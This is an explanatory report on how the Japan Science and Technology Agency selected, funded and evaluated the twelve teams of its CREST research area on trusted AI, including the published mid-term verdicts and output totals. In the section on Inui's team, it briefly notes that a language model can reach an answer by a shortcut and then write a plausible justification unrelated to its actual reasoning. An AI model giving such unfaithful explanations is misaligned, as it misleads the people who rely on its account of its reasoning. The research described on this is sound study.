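# How the Japan Science and Technology Agency evaluated its research area on trusted AI systems

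## The research area and how JST evaluates it

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that funds research, opened the research area "Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems" in 2020. Outside experts rated the area "excellent" (優れている) at its mid-term evaluation in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. The rating appears in the last line of JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, a three-page report on the area as a whole. The people who run the area had already evaluated the individual teams themselves.

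The area belongs to CREST, JST's programme for research teams. Each team works under one principal investigator for about five and a half years, and JST groups the teams by theme into research areas. Each area has a research supervisor, a scientist who selects, guides and evaluates its projects. The supervisor of this area is Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics. Twelve area advisers help Aizawa. Ten come from technical fields such as machine learning, computer vision and cryptography, one works on communications law, and one works on the philosophy of information.

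Every research area has to serve a strategic objective, which Japan's science ministry picks. This one serves "Trusted AI". The worry behind it, as the agency's English page JST's *Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems* puts it, is that deep learning is a black box with built-in biases, and that researchers need to deal with this before AI spreads further. The ministry's objective comes with three goals:

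1. New AI techniques that lead towards trusted AI, for example ones that join deep learning to explicit reasoning.
2. Techniques that give AI systems the reliability and safety society expects, such as explanations for a system's judgments or robustness when conditions change.
3. Techniques that keep data reliable and support people's own decisions, from detecting faked media to helping groups reach agreement.

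A project could aim at one or more of the three goals. Seiji Yamada's team, which studies how far people should rely on an AI's advice, appears under all three.

In JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), the report written for the area's mid-term evaluation, the supervisor, Aizawa, describes the aim as AI research centered on the person who trusts the AI. This is a harder goal than accuracy, and it matters for the evaluations because someone has to decide what would count as achieving it.

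### Choosing the teams

JST took applications in three yearly rounds. A paper screening produced a shortlist, and interviews decided the rest.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Planned spending (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 12 | 5 | 1,621 |
| 2021 | 49 | 10 | 4 | 1,213 |
| 2022 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 892 |
| Total | 128 | 31 | 12 | 3,729 |

About 9% of applicants got funding. (The cohort figures add up to 3,726 million, presumably because JST rounded the amounts for each project.) The 2021 and 2022 rounds also invited joint Japanese-French proposals, but none of the eight submitted was selected.

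The budget ceiling was 300 million yen per project, excluding overheads. By November 2024, eight of the twelve projects had exceeded it, most of them slightly. Takayuki Ito's project on online consensus-building exceeded it the most, at 387 million yen. JST does not explain the overshoot, but most of it probably came from extra money that Aizawa requested at CREST's budget reviews, held about three times a year. Aizawa relied on these requests instead of a large reserve, keeping back only about 16 million yen. Over four years, they brought in an extra 111 million yen.

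Applicants had to provide some of the criteria by which their projects would later be evaluated. They had to set clear milestones up to the mid-term point, define what they meant by trustworthiness, say how they would measure it, and explain what effect they expected on scholarship or society. They also had to justify the make-up of their team and include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists or industrial users where the subject called for it.

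### Plans, meetings and site visits

Between formal evaluations, the teams submit research plans and research reports each year. In May and November all the teams meet with Aizawa and the advisers, and since 2023 these meetings have been residential. After the November meeting, Aizawa meets each principal investigator individually to go over the comments, and the investigator works them into the next plan. Site visits take place online to fit the advisers' schedules, and usually at least two thirds of the advisers attend.

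Aizawa and the advisers judge the teams at this stage. JST publishes no formal criteria for it, but they seem to consider whether a team is making progress and whether its work still fits the area's aim. Their assessment can change a team's plan and sometimes its budget, since Aizawa decides which requests for extra money go forward first. When generative AI took off after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Aizawa pushed the affected teams to respond. Some added research on the inner workings of large language models, and one project designed and ran data-analysis competitions that use generative AI.

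The organisers also survey the advisers and participants during and after each meeting and use the answers to plan the next one. After the November 2023 meeting, advisers complained that some project teams had not shown what they meant by "trusted AI", so Aizawa scheduled two rounds of group discussion on that question in 2024.

### The project evaluations

JST conducts formal evaluations at two levels and sets different judges for each. The lower level is the project evaluation (課題評価), which covers a single team. Its rules are in JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業(新技術シーズ創出)の実施に関する規則（抜粋）* (2024), an extract from the March 2024 revision of the regulations for the wider programme that includes CREST.

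A project of five years or more gets a mid-term evaluation roughly three years in. The two main criteria are the project's progress towards its aims, including the outlook for the rest of the project, and how the team organises its work and spends its money. A third criterion, exchanges with the foreign partner, applies only to international joint projects. The supervisor judges the project with help from the advisers and, "as needed", from external experts whom JST picks. They hear the team's report and discuss it with the team. Afterwards the team is told the result and the reasons for it, and can respond. JST can then shift resources or revise the research plan.

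The same people carry out the ex-post evaluation, at or near the end of a project, but they use different criteria. The supervisor assesses whether the team achieved its aims and how its results have affected, or may later affect, science, society and the economy. Social impact is therefore a formal criterion only at this stage. Evaluators do raise it at mid-term, but the general rules do not require them to.

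The first cohort of five teams had its mid-term evaluation on October 18, 25 and 26, 2023. JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* reports the results in a few paragraphs for each team, with no grade or score. It lists Aizawa and all twelve advisers as evaluators, and "none" (該当なし) under "external evaluators".

The thirteen people who judged the projects had also been advising them for three years, and Aizawa had selected the projects with the advisers' help. A project that was going badly would reflect on the evaluators' choice of team and on their advice. JST does not explain, in either the published results or the rules, why it used no outside evaluators. The rules make them optional.

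The reason may be practical. Five projects, ranging from surgical robots to music recommendation, are a lot for an outsider to absorb in three days, and the advisers already knew them. Aizawa puts the advisers' attendance at the mid-term project evaluations at over 90%. A well-informed adviser may be the right judge for JST's stated purpose, which is to help a project reach its aims more effectively, but is a weaker judge of whether the project was worth the money.

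JST's conflict-of-interest rule, as in force in October 2023, appears in *戦略的創造研究推進事業(先端的低炭素化技術開発及び先端的カーボンニュートラル技術開発(ALCA-Next)を除く。)の実施に関する規則（抜粋）* (2023). It bars relatives, close collaborators and direct competitors of the person under evaluation, people in a close teacher-student or employment relationship with that person, and people from the same department, laboratory or company. JST can also exclude anyone else it considers an interested party. The list does not include people who selected or guided the project. The March 2024 revision widened the clause, for instance to senior managers of the researcher's university, but still did not include people who had guided the project.

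Aizawa and Isao Echizen, who leads the team on fake media, work at the same institute but in different divisions, so the clause as worded does not exclude Aizawa. JST lists the thirteen evaluators once for the whole round and does not record whether any of them took no part in evaluating a particular project.

### The area evaluation

The upper level of evaluation is the area evaluation (領域評価), which covers the whole research area, including how the supervisor ran it. Under JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業(新技術シーズ創出)の実施に関する規則（領域評価関係 抜粋）* (2024), the judges at this level are external experts whom JST selects. The mid-term evaluation should come about three to four years after the research starts. This one came slightly later, since the area started in October 2020 and Aizawa's report for the evaluation dates from February 2025.

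The experts judge the area mainly on its progress towards the strategic objective and the quality of its research management. JST uses the mid-term result to allocate resources and improve how the area is run. The ex-post evaluation comes too late for that, so JST applies its lessons to how it runs the programme in future. The supervisor can again respond to the result.

The outside experts' evaluation is a check on Aizawa, who does not sit in judgment at this level, and the experts used it to fault the weak links between teams, for example. It seems to be a much weaker check on the verdicts about individual teams. Under the rules, the experts work chiefly from the supervisor's account of the project results, which in this case is a 41-page document in which Aizawa describes twelve projects, nearly all in warm terms. The rules do not call for the experts to examine any team afresh. If the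 advisers had been too lenient with a project in 2023, the outside experts would have had trouble spotting it from the supervisor's report.

It is also hard to say who these experts were, because their report on the area does not name them. JST's *令和 5年度分野別共通評価委員リスト*, for fiscal 2023, names a six-member committee for information technology under Hiroto Yasuura, an emeritus professor of Kyushu University. JST says the committee gives advice across all the areas under evaluation, on improving its programmes and on future strategic objectives, which may not be the same as rating a single area. No equivalent list for fiscal 2024 turned up. JST also records that it asked the reviewers in an international review of the programme, covering mainly fiscal 2016 to 2020, how to improve the evaluation of research areas.

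The rating "excellent" is hard to interpret without knowing the other possible ratings. No published scale turned up, and neither the rules nor the report on the area contains one. The only available guide is the ratings other areas received. One earlier area was rated "excellent overall" (総合的に優れている) at mid-term and "outstanding" (非常に優れていた) at the end, so there is at least one rating above "excellent". It remains unclear how many ratings are below it and how often JST's experts use them.

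### Milestones in place of a stage gate

That earlier area, on AI technology for innovation, is also a useful comparison because its supervisor, Minoru Eto, used a stage gate, a mid-term cut that only some projects survive. All the teams began with small feasibility studies. Eto then kept about 60% of the teams and increased their funding. JST's *CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域中間評価報告書* lists eleven projects in this second phase.

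Aizawa took the opposite approach. There was no cut, and JST spread each team's budget over the full period. Aizawa expected the teams to have trouble recruiting, partly because of pay and conditions, and wanted to give them stability. A young researcher has little reason to join a project that might end in two years. Milestones were supposed to keep the teams on track instead. In the 2022 call for proposals, JST asked applicants for their goals for the full five and a half years and a milestone for year three, both as concrete as possible.

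Milestones put less pressure on teams than a stage gate would, though, because there is no set point at which a fixed share of projects must end. If a team misses a milestone, evaluators can criticise it, and JST can move money or change the plan. All twelve teams were still part of the research area in November 2024.

JST's experts have not settled whether Eto's method worked better. At mid-term they wanted to see the later results before judging it. In JST's final evaluation report, *CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域事後評価報告書*, they praised Eto's resolve and the results but noted mixed opinions about the stage gate, including the objection that it fits poorly with research at universities. They left it to JST to compare the area with others over time. Aizawa's area would be an obvious candidate for that comparison, but it has no final rating yet, and the two areas' mid-term ratings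 were worded almost identically.

### Evaluations held and still due

JST's project database entry for the area, *信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術* (2021), lists it as running from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. The three cohorts started in October of successive years, so they finish a year apart.

The second cohort must have had its mid-term evaluation by February 2025, because Aizawa names only the third cohort as still waiting for one. General searches found no published result for it, which is a little odd because JST did publish a fiscal 2024 evaluation of the 2021 cohort in another CREST area, on molecular systems. The report on the evaluation of the trusted AI area as a whole is undated. The molecular systems supervisor's slides for the same round, JST's *原子・分子の自在配列・配向技術と分子システム機能 研究領域中間評価* (2025), help to date it because they are dated February 21, 2025.

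| Evaluation | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-term, first cohort (5 projects) | October 18, 25 and 26, 2023 | Held and published |
| Mid-term, second cohort (4 projects) | By February 2025 | Held, going by the supervisor's report; no published result turned up |
| Mid-term, whole area | Fiscal 2024, probably February 2025 | Held and published |
| Mid-term, third cohort (3 projects) | Three-year mark in October 2025 | No published result turned up |
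| Ex-post, first cohort | Research due to end in March 2026 | No published result turned up |
| Ex-post, second cohort | Research due to end in March 2027 | Due around the end of the research |
| Ex-post, third cohort | Research due to end in March 2028 | Due around the end of the research |
| Ex-post, whole area | Area due to end in March 2028 | Due shortly before or after the end |

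## What the evaluators said about the individual teams

Each verdict JST published after the October 2023 evaluation describes what the team had achieved and then what it should do next. The criticism is polite and mostly phrased as hopes for the future, so even a mild complaint probably has some significance.

No ex-post evaluation is available, so the evidence on whether the five teams followed the instructions comes from Aizawa's report of February 2025 and the teams' annual reports on their own work. Neither source is neutral, and the latest annual reports found cover fiscal 2024, a year before the projects' planned end.

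### Ito: agents that help large groups agree

Takayuki Ito's team at Kyoto University builds online discussion platforms where software agents take part alongside people. Some agents look up information relevant to the discussion. Others draw out one person's preferences and opinions so that they can eventually act on that person's behalf. Ito calls this "hyperdemocracy".

In an earlier CREST project, which JST evaluated separately, Ito had already built a system for large online discussions, tried it out on Nagoya's city plan and in Kabul, and started a company to commercialise the work. Ito reported to JST that in fiscal 2021 the new team turned the existing D-Agree system into a prototype called X-Agree, which gives each user a personal page and is designed to give each one a personal agent.

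The evaluators thought the project was going well and singled out its field trials, above all the one in Afghanistan. When US forces withdrew from Kabul in August 2021, the team and a partner company kept the discussion system running. In a report to JST, Aizawa describes how they hid users' names for safety, collected people's complaints and worries, and passed the information on to UN-Habitat, the UN agency for housing and cities. People were clearly willing to use the system in terrible conditions. The project is about agreement, but Aizawa doesn't mention any that came out of the trial.

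Four social experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with between 20 and 200 people, are more relevant. Participants held discussions with several agents present, and the team used questionnaires to track how their opinions changed. In a case study, ethnic prejudice and anxiety about other groups fell when a conversational agent facilitated the discussion and rose when no agent did. Ito's fiscal 2023 report to JST lists a paper in *Communications Psychology* by Sofia Sahab and colleagues on the Afghan work.

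That is a good result, because it includes a comparison and the outcome matters. But the evaluators told Ito to explain what "better" consensus-building means from the standpoint of trustworthy AI, how to evaluate it objectively, and what the project's final goal is. They also wanted the trials planned more systematically.

The evaluators don't explain why the experiments weren't enough, but a likely reason is that questionnaires don't show why opinions changed. If 200 people discuss a new road with a few AI agents and support for it rises from 40% to 60%, a questionnaire will measure the change but not whether people heard a good argument, gave in to a persistent chatbot, or got tired of arguing. A fall in prejudice is more clearly good, but two groups can like each other more and still agree on a bad plan.

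The project's own mid-term targets didn't require the team to find out whether its agents improve anything. According to Ito, the targets were to build one prototype and run at least three social experiments, and the team met both.

Ito's team already had a measure of sorts, the Discussion Quality Index (DQI), which scores how well people deliberate. Ito told JST that the team applied it in fiscal 2022 to a real public deliberation on whether a referendum should decide the restart of a nuclear plant. The published evaluation doesn't mention the index. The index covers only the discussion, and a good discussion can still end in a poor agreement or none.

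By March 2025 the team had made some progress towards a yardstick. Ito's fiscal 2024 report to JST describes a new quality measure, based on the DQI, that a language model scores automatically, which makes it practical to score very large discussions. The measure applies to the discussion, not the agreement, and the scoring risks being circular if language models grade debates they took part in. Ito had also planned larger randomised controlled trials, but the report doesn't describe one or set out a final goal.

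That report does contain some useful findings on the experiments. People changed their opinions after talking with the agents, and in some cases agreed with an opinion that an agent had put forward. When the agents started debating among themselves, however, this discouraged people from joining in. A platform could therefore look very lively while the humans drift away, which is one more reason to want a proper measure of success. (Ito gives the scale of the Indonesian work as 300 to 500 people, against Aizawa's 20 to 200. One may be a total and the other the size of each experiment, but neither of them explains the difference.)

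The project is well ahead of most others in the area in practical use. Local governments, schools and companies use D-Agree through Ito's start-up, AGREEBIT. Aizawa calls D-Agree the first service of its kind in Japan and the only one in the world, and AGREEBIT advertises it the same way. In the city of Saga, the team tested a system that maps a face-to-face discussion and adds the opinions of simulated citizens. The system won the top prize in a Japanese urban data competition, and Ito reports that it has since spread to Nagoya and Odawara.

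The outside experts who evaluated the whole area for JST called the project's topic exactly right for trusted AI and noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had cited the work. They did not repeat the request for a standard of measurement.

### Inui: AI that explains its judgments in language

Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University wants AI systems to explain their judgments in words, as a person would. One half of the project works on how a system reasons and produces an explanation. The other half studies explanation as communication, including what makes people accept one.

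JST's evaluators praised the academic results, particularly algorithms that combine theoretical linguistics with deep learning. But they said the two halves of the project were not well enough connected and the work had no social application yet, although joint research with companies had started to produce results. They "strongly" asked for closer links between the groups and with other teams in the area, better management to bring the groups' expertise together, and more attention to AI safety.

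The connection matters because people need explanations that they can follow and that reflect the reasoning inside the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. A language model can reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a sensible-looking justification that has nothing to do with how it got there. A convincing justification of this kind is dangerous, but even a faithful explanation is no use if people can't follow it.

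Inui's own group has made progress on the first problem. In the fiscal 2024 report to JST, Inui describes finding that language models store numerical facts about things in simple, low-dimensional parts of their internal representations and use these parts when they reason. Another group is connecting neural networks to a formal logic of sentence meaning.

A group led by the philosopher Minao Kukita ran online experiments on misinformation. Aizawa reports to JST that more people than expected avoided fact-checks of false claims they believed, and that changing the order or presentation of the articles might help. The group has since built a dialogue system that presents corrections interactively, but has only piloted it so far, with encouraging results.

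The fiscal 2024 report doesn't suggest that the two halves were combined. Inui describes the work group by group and mentions no joint result. The report lists eight representative papers, and none has more than one of the four group leaders as an author. The list is only a selection, so there may be joint work elsewhere.

The report gives little evidence of social application either. It mentions talks, articles and study meetings and, in Aizawa's case, joint research with companies on building knowledge bases for industry. The area's outside experts singled out Inui's theoretical work on language models for its international standing but did not discuss social application.

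### Echizen: detecting fake media

Isao Echizen's team works on fake video, audio and text made with AI. It generates fakes, detects them, tries to make them harmless, and studies how false information spreads. It also uses the same techniques to protect people's privacy. Echizen told JST that in fiscal 2022 the team found a way to replace pedestrians in a video with artificial figures, so that nobody can identify the pedestrians by the way they walk.

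JST's evaluators gave this team one of their most favorable reviews. They praised its papers, public benchmark datasets and work with the media, as well as SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that detects fake videos of faces. The team holds a basic patent on the method and has licensed the program for a fee. This licensing led to what the evaluators call the first real service of this kind in Japan. By February 2025 the licensees included large companies and public bodies, according to Aizawa's report to JST.

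The project received two minor instructions, to link its groups better as the technology goes into use and to keep responding quickly to developments abroad. Aizawa doesn't return to the links between the groups. On the second point, Echizen's fiscal 2024 report to JST describes tests in which self-supervised vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were good at picking up signs of a deepfake. The team also identified ten persuasion techniques in a propaganda dataset and proposed a way to detect them.

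Neither the 2023 verdict, nor Aizawa's report, nor the area evaluation gives an error rate for SYNTHETIQ VISION, meaning how often it misses a fake or flags a real video. This is the first thing a customer should ask about, and the error rate can rise each time someone releases a better video generator. The evaluators may have seen such figures in the team's presentation, but the published case for the detector rests on its patent, licences and publicity, including 204 media appearances.

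The project has also brought the team other work. Aizawa reports that four national projects selected the team. *SYNTHETIQ X* (Echizen, 2024) describes a separate government-funded project to build a research platform with a large dataset of real and fake material, along with models for producing fakes and defending against them.

### Goto: music recommendations that users can explore

Masataka Goto's team at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) builds music recommenders whose behavior users can inspect and change. The team is concerned that people can be steered by recommendations, trust them too much, or become confined to what is recommended. In *信頼されるExplorable推薦基盤技術の実現*, Goto contrasts this approach with the more common one of making a system explain itself. Users of an "explorable" system can try different settings and see what happens.

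JST's evaluators had no real complaint about this team. They liked the idea of explorability as a complement to explanation, and they found that the computer scientists, neurophysiologists and social psychologists worked together well, which they did not say of Inui's team. They most praised how this team cycles quickly between research, development and public service, which they called a new approach to research on trusted AI.

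The public service is a group of music sites called Kiite. The newest, Kiite World, shows users a picture of the recommender's internal state. It opened in July 2023, three months before the evaluation. Aizawa tells JST that users are very satisfied and often organise events on the site, but gives no usage or survey figures.

The evaluators asked the team to do more basic research in the rest of the project, both on reading musical taste from bodily and brain signals and on measuring how readily people accept recommendations. Aizawa reports that by February 2025 the team had a prototype that recommends music from physiological measurements and was working on a psychological scale to measure acceptance. Goto (2024), in *信頼される Explorable推薦基盤技術の実現*, adds that the team had extended the public service and analysed its usage logs.

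So this team largely did what the evaluators asked. It also had the easiest setting, because a bad song recommendation only wastes three minutes of the listener's time. That makes it possible to release things early and fix them later, which surgeons can't do. Goto expects the approach to carry over to other kinds of recommendation after the project ends, but the evaluators didn't discuss how well it would.

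### Mori: surgical robots that express uncertainty

Kensaku Mori's team at Nagoya University works on medical robots that take account of uncertainty. The project's JST CREST page lists three strands: the underlying AI, a robot that assists in endoscopic surgery, and a robot for very fine manipulation. The manipulation robot guides the operator's hand along the path it estimates to be best, and adapts its guidance when that estimate is less certain.

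JST's evaluators praised the team for taking on a field with great social need, for its academic results, and for trials that had products in sight. Their list of instructions was the most demanding of the five, though. They wanted the team to:

- speed up towards its final goal of robots that doctors trust;
- do more that existing image analysis and surgical robots can't already do;
- connect its work on uncertainty to trust in AI, with closer links between the groups;
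- look for methods and scales to evaluate this, and make its tests of trustworthiness more concrete.

The third and fourth points identify a real gap. Showing a surgeon that the AI is unsure about the edge of a tumour might make the surgeon look more carefully at that spot. It might also make the surgeon ignore the system, even when it's right, or become a warning that everyone learns to click away. Nobody can tell which without measuring what doctors do with and without the display.

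Applicants had to include a way to measure trustworthiness, but three years later the evaluators were still asking both Mori and Ito for one.

No annual report from Mori's team turned up, so the only later account is Aizawa's report to JST. Aizawa describes good technical work, such as estimating depth from flat images taken during keyhole surgery. The team had applied for a patent on a system for assisted reproduction and was preparing a joint project with a microscope maker, a medical university and a research institute. The report mentions an evaluation of the endoscopic robot but no measure of doctors' trust.

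In their report on the area for JST, the outside experts gave examples of notable results from the other four 2020 teams, but none from Mori's. They also hoped for further progress on real-world systems and human cognition, and surgical robots would fit the first of these.

### The 2021 teams, in the supervisor's account

There are no published verdicts on the four teams chosen in 2021, so the main source is Aizawa's account to JST. It contains plenty of praise and almost no criticism of individual teams.

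**Hisashi Kashima** (Kyoto University) studies how to divide work between people and AI, for example by combining a few expert labels with many cheaper ones from the crowd. The team runs a data-analysis competition platform called Big Data University, and an education company uses some of its modelling techniques. Kashima told JST in the fiscal 2024 report that language models can now do many of the jobs that people used to do in such systems, so the team is redesigning its framework around them.

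**Shinya Takamaeda** (University of Tokyo) works on federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sharing their raw data. The team defines trust as privacy, fairness, adaptation to changing conditions and low energy use. Its results include an energy-saving chip and a landslide monitoring system that uses satellite data. Aizawa reports that local officials and construction firms have confirmed the monitoring system is useful for enforcing a new law on earthworks.

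**Ichiro Takeuchi** (Nagoya University) has perhaps the most clearly defined notion of reliability in the area, namely whether an AI's finding is statistically significant. Ordinary significance tests can mislead here because the AI chooses what to test. Suppose it looks at 20 independent patches of pure noise in a brain scan and picks the most unusual one. That patch will appear significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

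Takeuchi's team uses a method called selective inference, which corrects for the choice. Instead of asking how likely such an extreme result is by chance, it asks how likely it is *given that the AI picked this patch to test*:

p = P(result at least this extreme | the AI selected this hypothesis, and there is no real effect)

Statisticians first developed the method for simpler, linear models. Aizawa credits the team with the first such test for deep learning that is valid with limited data, and says it now works for transformers and diffusion models. Takeuchi's report to JST describes applying the test to AI diagnosis from tissue samples. A statistically significant result can still be a wrong diagnosis, because the test only addresses chance.

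**Seiji Yamada** (National Institute of Informatics) works on the problem that Mori's evaluators raised. The team models when a person trusts an AI too much or too little, then gives them a "calibration cue", a nudge to think again. Its main application is reading chest X-rays, where a doctor and an AI decide together. In early 2025 this was a prototype at the simple demonstration stage. Yamada told JST that experiments with participants had confirmed that cues work when shown in mixed reality. Mori and Yamada seem like natural partners. Aizawa puts them in the same thematic group but doesn't mention any joint work.

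### The 2022 teams, before their evaluation

Aizawa gave JST only brief progress notes on the three newest teams.

**Atsushi Shimada** (Kyushu University) analyses data on how students learn. The team has built models that predict early in a course who is likely to drop out, and others that show which study habits are associated with good grades. Aizawa describes improved accuracy but doesn't report whether any student has done better as a result.

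**Shohei Shimizu** (Shiga University) develops methods for inferring cause and effect from data when experts don't know enough to draw the causal diagram themselves. The team is applying them to health insurance records covering about 400,000 people a year, to see how health guidance affects later check-ups, and to toxicity tests on medaka fish. It has published its code with tutorials.

**Mahito Sugiyama** (National Institute of Informatics) is trying to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which is easier to interpret. The project centers on a stable method for breaking large, multidimensional tables of data into simpler parts that people can interpret. The team also added logical rules to an object-recognition system of the kind used in self-driving cars, which won first and third place in a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

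## The mid-term verdict on the research area as a whole

The outside experts who evaluated the area for JST in fiscal 2024 rated it "excellent" (優れている). In their report, they call the research high-level by international standards and approve of most of what Aizawa did as supervisor. They also list things to fix, including weak cooperation between the teams.

Under JST's rules on area evaluations, the evaluators set the specific criteria. JST publishes a five-letter scale, from S down to D, but uses it to grade its own performance as an agency, as in its performance report for fiscal 2024. The mid-term verdict can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the verdicts on other areas.

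JST's experts rated Eto's area "excellent overall" at mid-term, probably using "overall" because they also rated aspects of the area separately. They called its management "excellent" and expected a "high level" of contribution to science and to society. Aizawa's area got no such separate ratings, so the difference in wording is too small to rank the two areas.

A third CREST area, on mathematics and information science, got the same rating as Aizawa's in fiscal 2023. JST's experts rated it "excellent" even though they thought its advisers lacked some important expertise, some were a poor match for their assigned projects, and its managers leaned a little too heavily on publications in famous journals. Three areas are a small sample, but "excellent" may be the usual mid-term rating for a healthy CREST area.

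### What the teams produced

The experts support their praise with totals for the whole area, but they give no baseline or figures from other areas. For comparison, the table also includes the totals that JST's experts reported for the mathematics area at mid-term and for Eto's area at the end.

| | Trusted AI (mid-term) | Mathematics and information (mid-term) | Eto's area (final, second phase only) |
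|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers, international / domestic | 530 / 46 | 508 / 20 | 575 / 25 |
| Invited talks, international / domestic | 103 / 196 | 176 / 186 | 125 / 280 |
| Patent applications, international / domestic | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 |
| Awards | 128 | 68 | Not given |
| Media items and press releases | 456 | 28 | 15 (press releases only) |
| Software and data | Released by almost every team | 20 software releases, from just over 40% of projects | 11 releases |
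| Rating | Excellent | Excellent | Outstanding |

The comparison is rough because the areas differ in field, number of teams and how long they had been running. Still, 576 papers looks like a normal number for a CREST area of this kind. The trusted AI area stands out for its awards and especially its media coverage, which is about 16 times the mathematics area's total.

Nearly all of that coverage seems to come from two teams. The experts attribute 204 media items to Echizen's team, which works on fake media, and 228 to Goto's music team. That makes 432, about 95% of the total if JST counted everything the same way. The other ten teams would then have 24 items between them, slightly fewer than the mathematics area had.

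That is suspiciously low, given that Ito's work in Afghanistan alone was covered in newspapers. The team figures and the area total may follow different counting rules, and JST doesn't explain either. Still, deepfakes and music unsurprisingly get more attention than federated learning or causal inference. The 456 items are decent evidence that two teams are good at reaching the public, but we can learn very little from them about the area as a whole.

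The papers are less lopsided, but Echizen's team still wrote many of them. Aizawa told JST that the team had published 49 peer-reviewed journal papers and 123 peer-reviewed papers at international conferences. If the area's total includes all 172, this one team out of twelve wrote about 30% of the papers. The awards are spread more evenly. Echizen's and Goto's teams won 23 of the 128, or 18%, close to the 17% they would have if all twelve teams had won the same number.

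The experts also say that many papers appeared in well-known journals and conferences, but they don't give a number. The experts who evaluated the mathematics area counted 152 such publications and named venues, including the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

The experts made no comment on the six patent applications. In the mathematics area, the experts responded to the same number by asking for a more strategic approach to patents, and at the mid-term evaluation of Eto's area, they found ten applications worryingly few. The trusted AI teams may have a good reason for filing so few, since they publish so much of their software openly. Takamaeda's team does this as a deliberate strategy, and Aizawa reports that some of its code has more than 100 "stars" (bookmarks from other users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Companies have approached the team about using its code in products.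 This is better evidence of the software's value than a count of releases, but there is no comparable information for most of the teams.

The experts also count 151 workshops. Aizawa's own count, which stops at the end of fiscal 2023, is 77 symposia, 137 workshops and organised sessions, 6 special journal issues and 35 other activities.

None of these totals measures people's trust in AI, which is the subject of the research area. A team could publish many papers and win awards without anyone trusting an AI system more, or for better reasons. It would be more useful to know how many of the systems the teams had tested with real users, and whether those users relied on them when they should have. Aizawa concedes that evaluation involving users could be difficult for projects still at the trial stage, and promises to give the teams feedback on this before their next evaluations.

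Experts working for JST had earlier made a similar point about Eto's area, where each team had to write a statement of what it wanted to achieve. They said that paper counts were not an appropriate way to judge the science, though they also mentioned the area's more than 500 papers.

### How Aizawa ran the area

The experts first praise the management for its choice of projects. They credit Aizawa with a balanced selection under four headings, each with three teams: solving social problems, cooperation between people and AI, understanding how AI works, and building technical foundations. However, Aizawa's report to JST uses these headings to summarize the twelve teams' work and does not include them in its list of three selection principles. The even split may therefore reflect how the teams were grouped after they were chosen. The selection is still broad, ranging from tensor mathematics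 to surgical robots.

The experts were also impressed by how fast Aizawa revised the teams' plans when generative AI took off, in some cases steering teams towards harder problems. Neither the experts nor Aizawa give dates for the changes, so their speed is hard to check, but there are good signs that the changes helped. Inui's team added its theoretical work on language models, which the experts singled out, only after these models had begun to improve rapidly. Kashima's work with language models was not in the original plan either.

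The experts want the teams to keep revising their original plans in the second half of the research. That makes sense in such a fast-moving field, but it is hard to reconcile with the milestones that were supposed to keep the teams on track. If a team can rewrite its plan every year, it can also quietly drop a milestone it was about to miss. The later evaluations will be hard to interpret unless someone records which targets changed and why.

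The experts liked the twelve seminars in which each team taught the others the basics of its field, such as the neurophysiology of music or the design of chips for machine learning. The seminars were also open to researchers from PRESTO, JST's programme for individual scientists, which has its own area on trusted AI.

Aizawa's attendance figures are less encouraging. The first nine seminars, held between March 2021 and May 2022, drew an average of 41 people. The last three, in which the 2022 teams introduced themselves, drew an average of 21. PRESTO researchers accounted for only 33 of the 431 attendances. Sugiyama's team did not give its introductory seminar, the last of the series, until April 2024, a year and a half after its project began.

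The experts thought Aizawa had used the budget well to motivate teams. Aizawa also calls the extra 111 million yen from the budget reviews a major incentive. That is about 3% of the area's planned spending, or roughly 9 million yen per team if divided equally, which could pay for some equipment or a researcher for a while. Aizawa doesn't say which teams got the money or what they did with it.

Aizawa urged the teams' young members to apply to the AIP Challenge, a yearly scheme that lets them pursue their own research. It is run by the AIP Network Lab, which links JST's research areas on AI and related subjects. Between 2021 and 2024, the area's young researchers won 47 grants, more than those of any other area in the network. Few of the results include such a comparison, though this one would be more convincing with the number of applicants or the size of each area.

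The experts also note that many young researchers lead groups within the teams and that many have moved to better positions. They give no number for the promotions, and some of these people would have been promoted anyway. At the area meeting in November 2023, the advisers complained that they asked most of the questions and the young researchers asked few. Aizawa responded by having the principal investigators present their progress as posters, so that people could talk to them directly.

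The experts say the research area did much to build an international network. The evidence is mainly workshops, including one every year from 2021 to 2024 with ERCIM, a European consortium for computer science and mathematics. A three-day workshop near Paris in July 2022 brought computer scientists together with researchers from the humanities and social sciences.

Joint research has been harder to start. From June 2023 Aizawa's side looked for a partner through the US National Science Foundation, and two researchers went to an event at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. They concluded that a suitable partner would be difficult to find.

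### Too little cooperation between teams

The experts' main complaint about the management is that cooperation within the area "does not necessarily seem sufficient". The wording is polite, but the problem is fairly serious, because the experts also point out that such cooperation is part of the purpose of CREST. If the twelve teams work separately, JST gains little by funding them as one area instead of through separate grants.

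The experts accept that the pandemic was partly to blame. Aizawa also notes that the area's events had to start online and that the full meetings became hybrid only in 2022. But the problem outlasted the online meetings. In November 2023, the advisers told Aizawa that links were missing between some projects, and even between groups inside the same project. For the 2024 group discussions, Aizawa put principal investigators and advisers into four mixed groups, partly to bring the teams closer together.

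Those discussions got people talking, but Aizawa's report to JST doesn't describe a joint paper, dataset or system by any two of the twelve teams. Aizawa would probably have mentioned a good one.

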